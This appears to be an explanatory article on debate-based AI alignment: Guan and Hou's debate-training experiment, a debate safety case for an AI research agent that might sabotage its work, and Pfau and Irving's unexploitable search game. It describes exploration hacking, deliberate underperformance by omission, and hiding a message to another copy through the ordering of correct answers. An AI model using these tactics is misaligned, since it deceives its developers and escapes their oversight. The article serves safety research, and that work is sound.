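Guan and Hou's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the debaters settled into degenerate strategies because of a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and training by gradient descent. Alice received only about 20 updates in 100 iterations, and her behavior barely changed, so the experiment can't show where successful training would lead. Guan and Hou themselves name small models, limited computing power and shallow debates as likely causes. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, which the protocol was designed to handle.

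The experiment shows that a reward with the right equilibrium isn't enough when debaters can't yet split a claim sensibly and the judge's errors make the reward noisy. Guan and Hou recommend first making the judge reliable and training Bob separately on a curated set of subclaims, then training the two debaters together, and testing obfuscation last.

Training of this general kind can work at scale. Li and colleagues mention *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a large mathematics project in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. But this isn't prover-estimator debate, and mathematical proofs are easier to check than most arguments people have to judge.

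### What a safety case needs besides theorems

In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that a system can be used safely for a given purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. One copy of the agent advises developers and can't run code. Another works in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a report before the developers reset the data center.

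The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong on at most a small share of questions.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't lead to unacceptable outcomes in this setting.

The debate theorems directly support only the second claim, and they assume good human judgments on the questions that debates end in. The sketch dates from May 2025, before the correction to prover-estimator debate narrowed the class of arguments the protocol can handle. According to the sketch, the protocol should return no answer when an argument is unstable, which would make it less useful. The Alignment Project is more cautious and warns that on problems without a perfect answer, the debate "could output anything". Alice must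 always answer yes or no, so a developer would have to tell from her payoffs which answers to discard.

The first claim depends on evidence about training. The main threat to it is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a high-scoring strategy during training so that training can't reinforce it. For example, Bob might keep a counterargument from people by never using it. According to the sketch, nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

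One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward barely falls, in the sketch this is evidence against exploration hacking. But the result would be the same if Bob also held back during the extra training. The Alignment Project asks for a protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking, perhaps by letting debaters extend answers that are correct but could be better.

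Another theorem helps with the third claim. Let D be the most harm one decision can do, and k the delay before retraining takes effect. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is on the order of D · k · √T. A hundred times as many decisions cause only about ten times as much loss. Debate doesn't provide a perfect objective, though, so the developer has to show that debate's reward is accurate enough.

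The fourth claim is mostly about the setting, including the security of the data center and how much the advising copy could achieve by persuasion. According to the sketch, a strong safety argument isn't possible with current techniques.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a system after it has been built, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch covers training and continued use, but it concentrates on one hazard, sabotage by the agent.

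### Messages hidden in correct answers

Even if the judge never makes mistakes about correctness, Alice can still choose among correct answers. For example, she could list the 60 studies of a drug in any order. The order can encode 272 bits, enough for a 34-character message to another copy of herself, and Bob would find no false statement to attack. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls this the exploitable search problem. In its main example, an AI system gives sound advice on which experiments to run but consistently fails to mention what the researchers have overlooked.

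A reader replied that the example is a case of deliberate underperformance, because an answer that pointed out the oversight would score better. Debate could then help if people recognize the problem once Bob explains it. The harder case is an answer that scores as well as possible and also serves a hidden goal, such as code with a security hole too subtle for people to recognize.

One remedy is to make Alice choose at random among equally good answers. Training can reward randomness in general, but she could earn that reward by varying variable names while keeping the security hole. Another idea is to limit her choice by accepting only answers that a random hash function maps to zero, but this becomes infeasible when there are thousands of bits of free choice. The Alignment Project also points out that she could reword an answer until it passes.

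Pfau and Irving propose a game instead. Bob secretly chooses a classifier that labels some outputs as "evil". Alice produces an output and wins if the classifier doesn't flag it. If the classifier flags it, Bob wins only if he can produce an unflagged output that scores about as well. Alice can't know which features Bob will flag, so she has to spread her choices. With unlimited computing power, her equilibrium strategy is to pick uniformly among all high-scoring outputs. If there is a good output of similar quality near every bad one, at least half of her outputs are good.

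Half is a weak guarantee, and a reader argued that the game could even make a well-behaved Alice behave worse. Bob could flag all the harmless outputs, so she would have to produce harmful ones to avoid losing. Pfau replied that this is unlikely if nearly all high-scoring outputs are harmless. He also expects the game to make it hard for Alice to pursue the same hidden goal across many tasks, but he doubts that it can prevent harm when a single bad output would be a disaster.

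One reader preferred to keep the model's behavior close to what a person would do, which directly discourages strange choices. Pfau objected that this requires new human demonstrations during training and may limit the model to human ability. Neither had compared the two methods in an experiment. Pfau suggested training a model to write code with security holes, then training it on the game and measuring how quickly the rate of these holes returns to normal.
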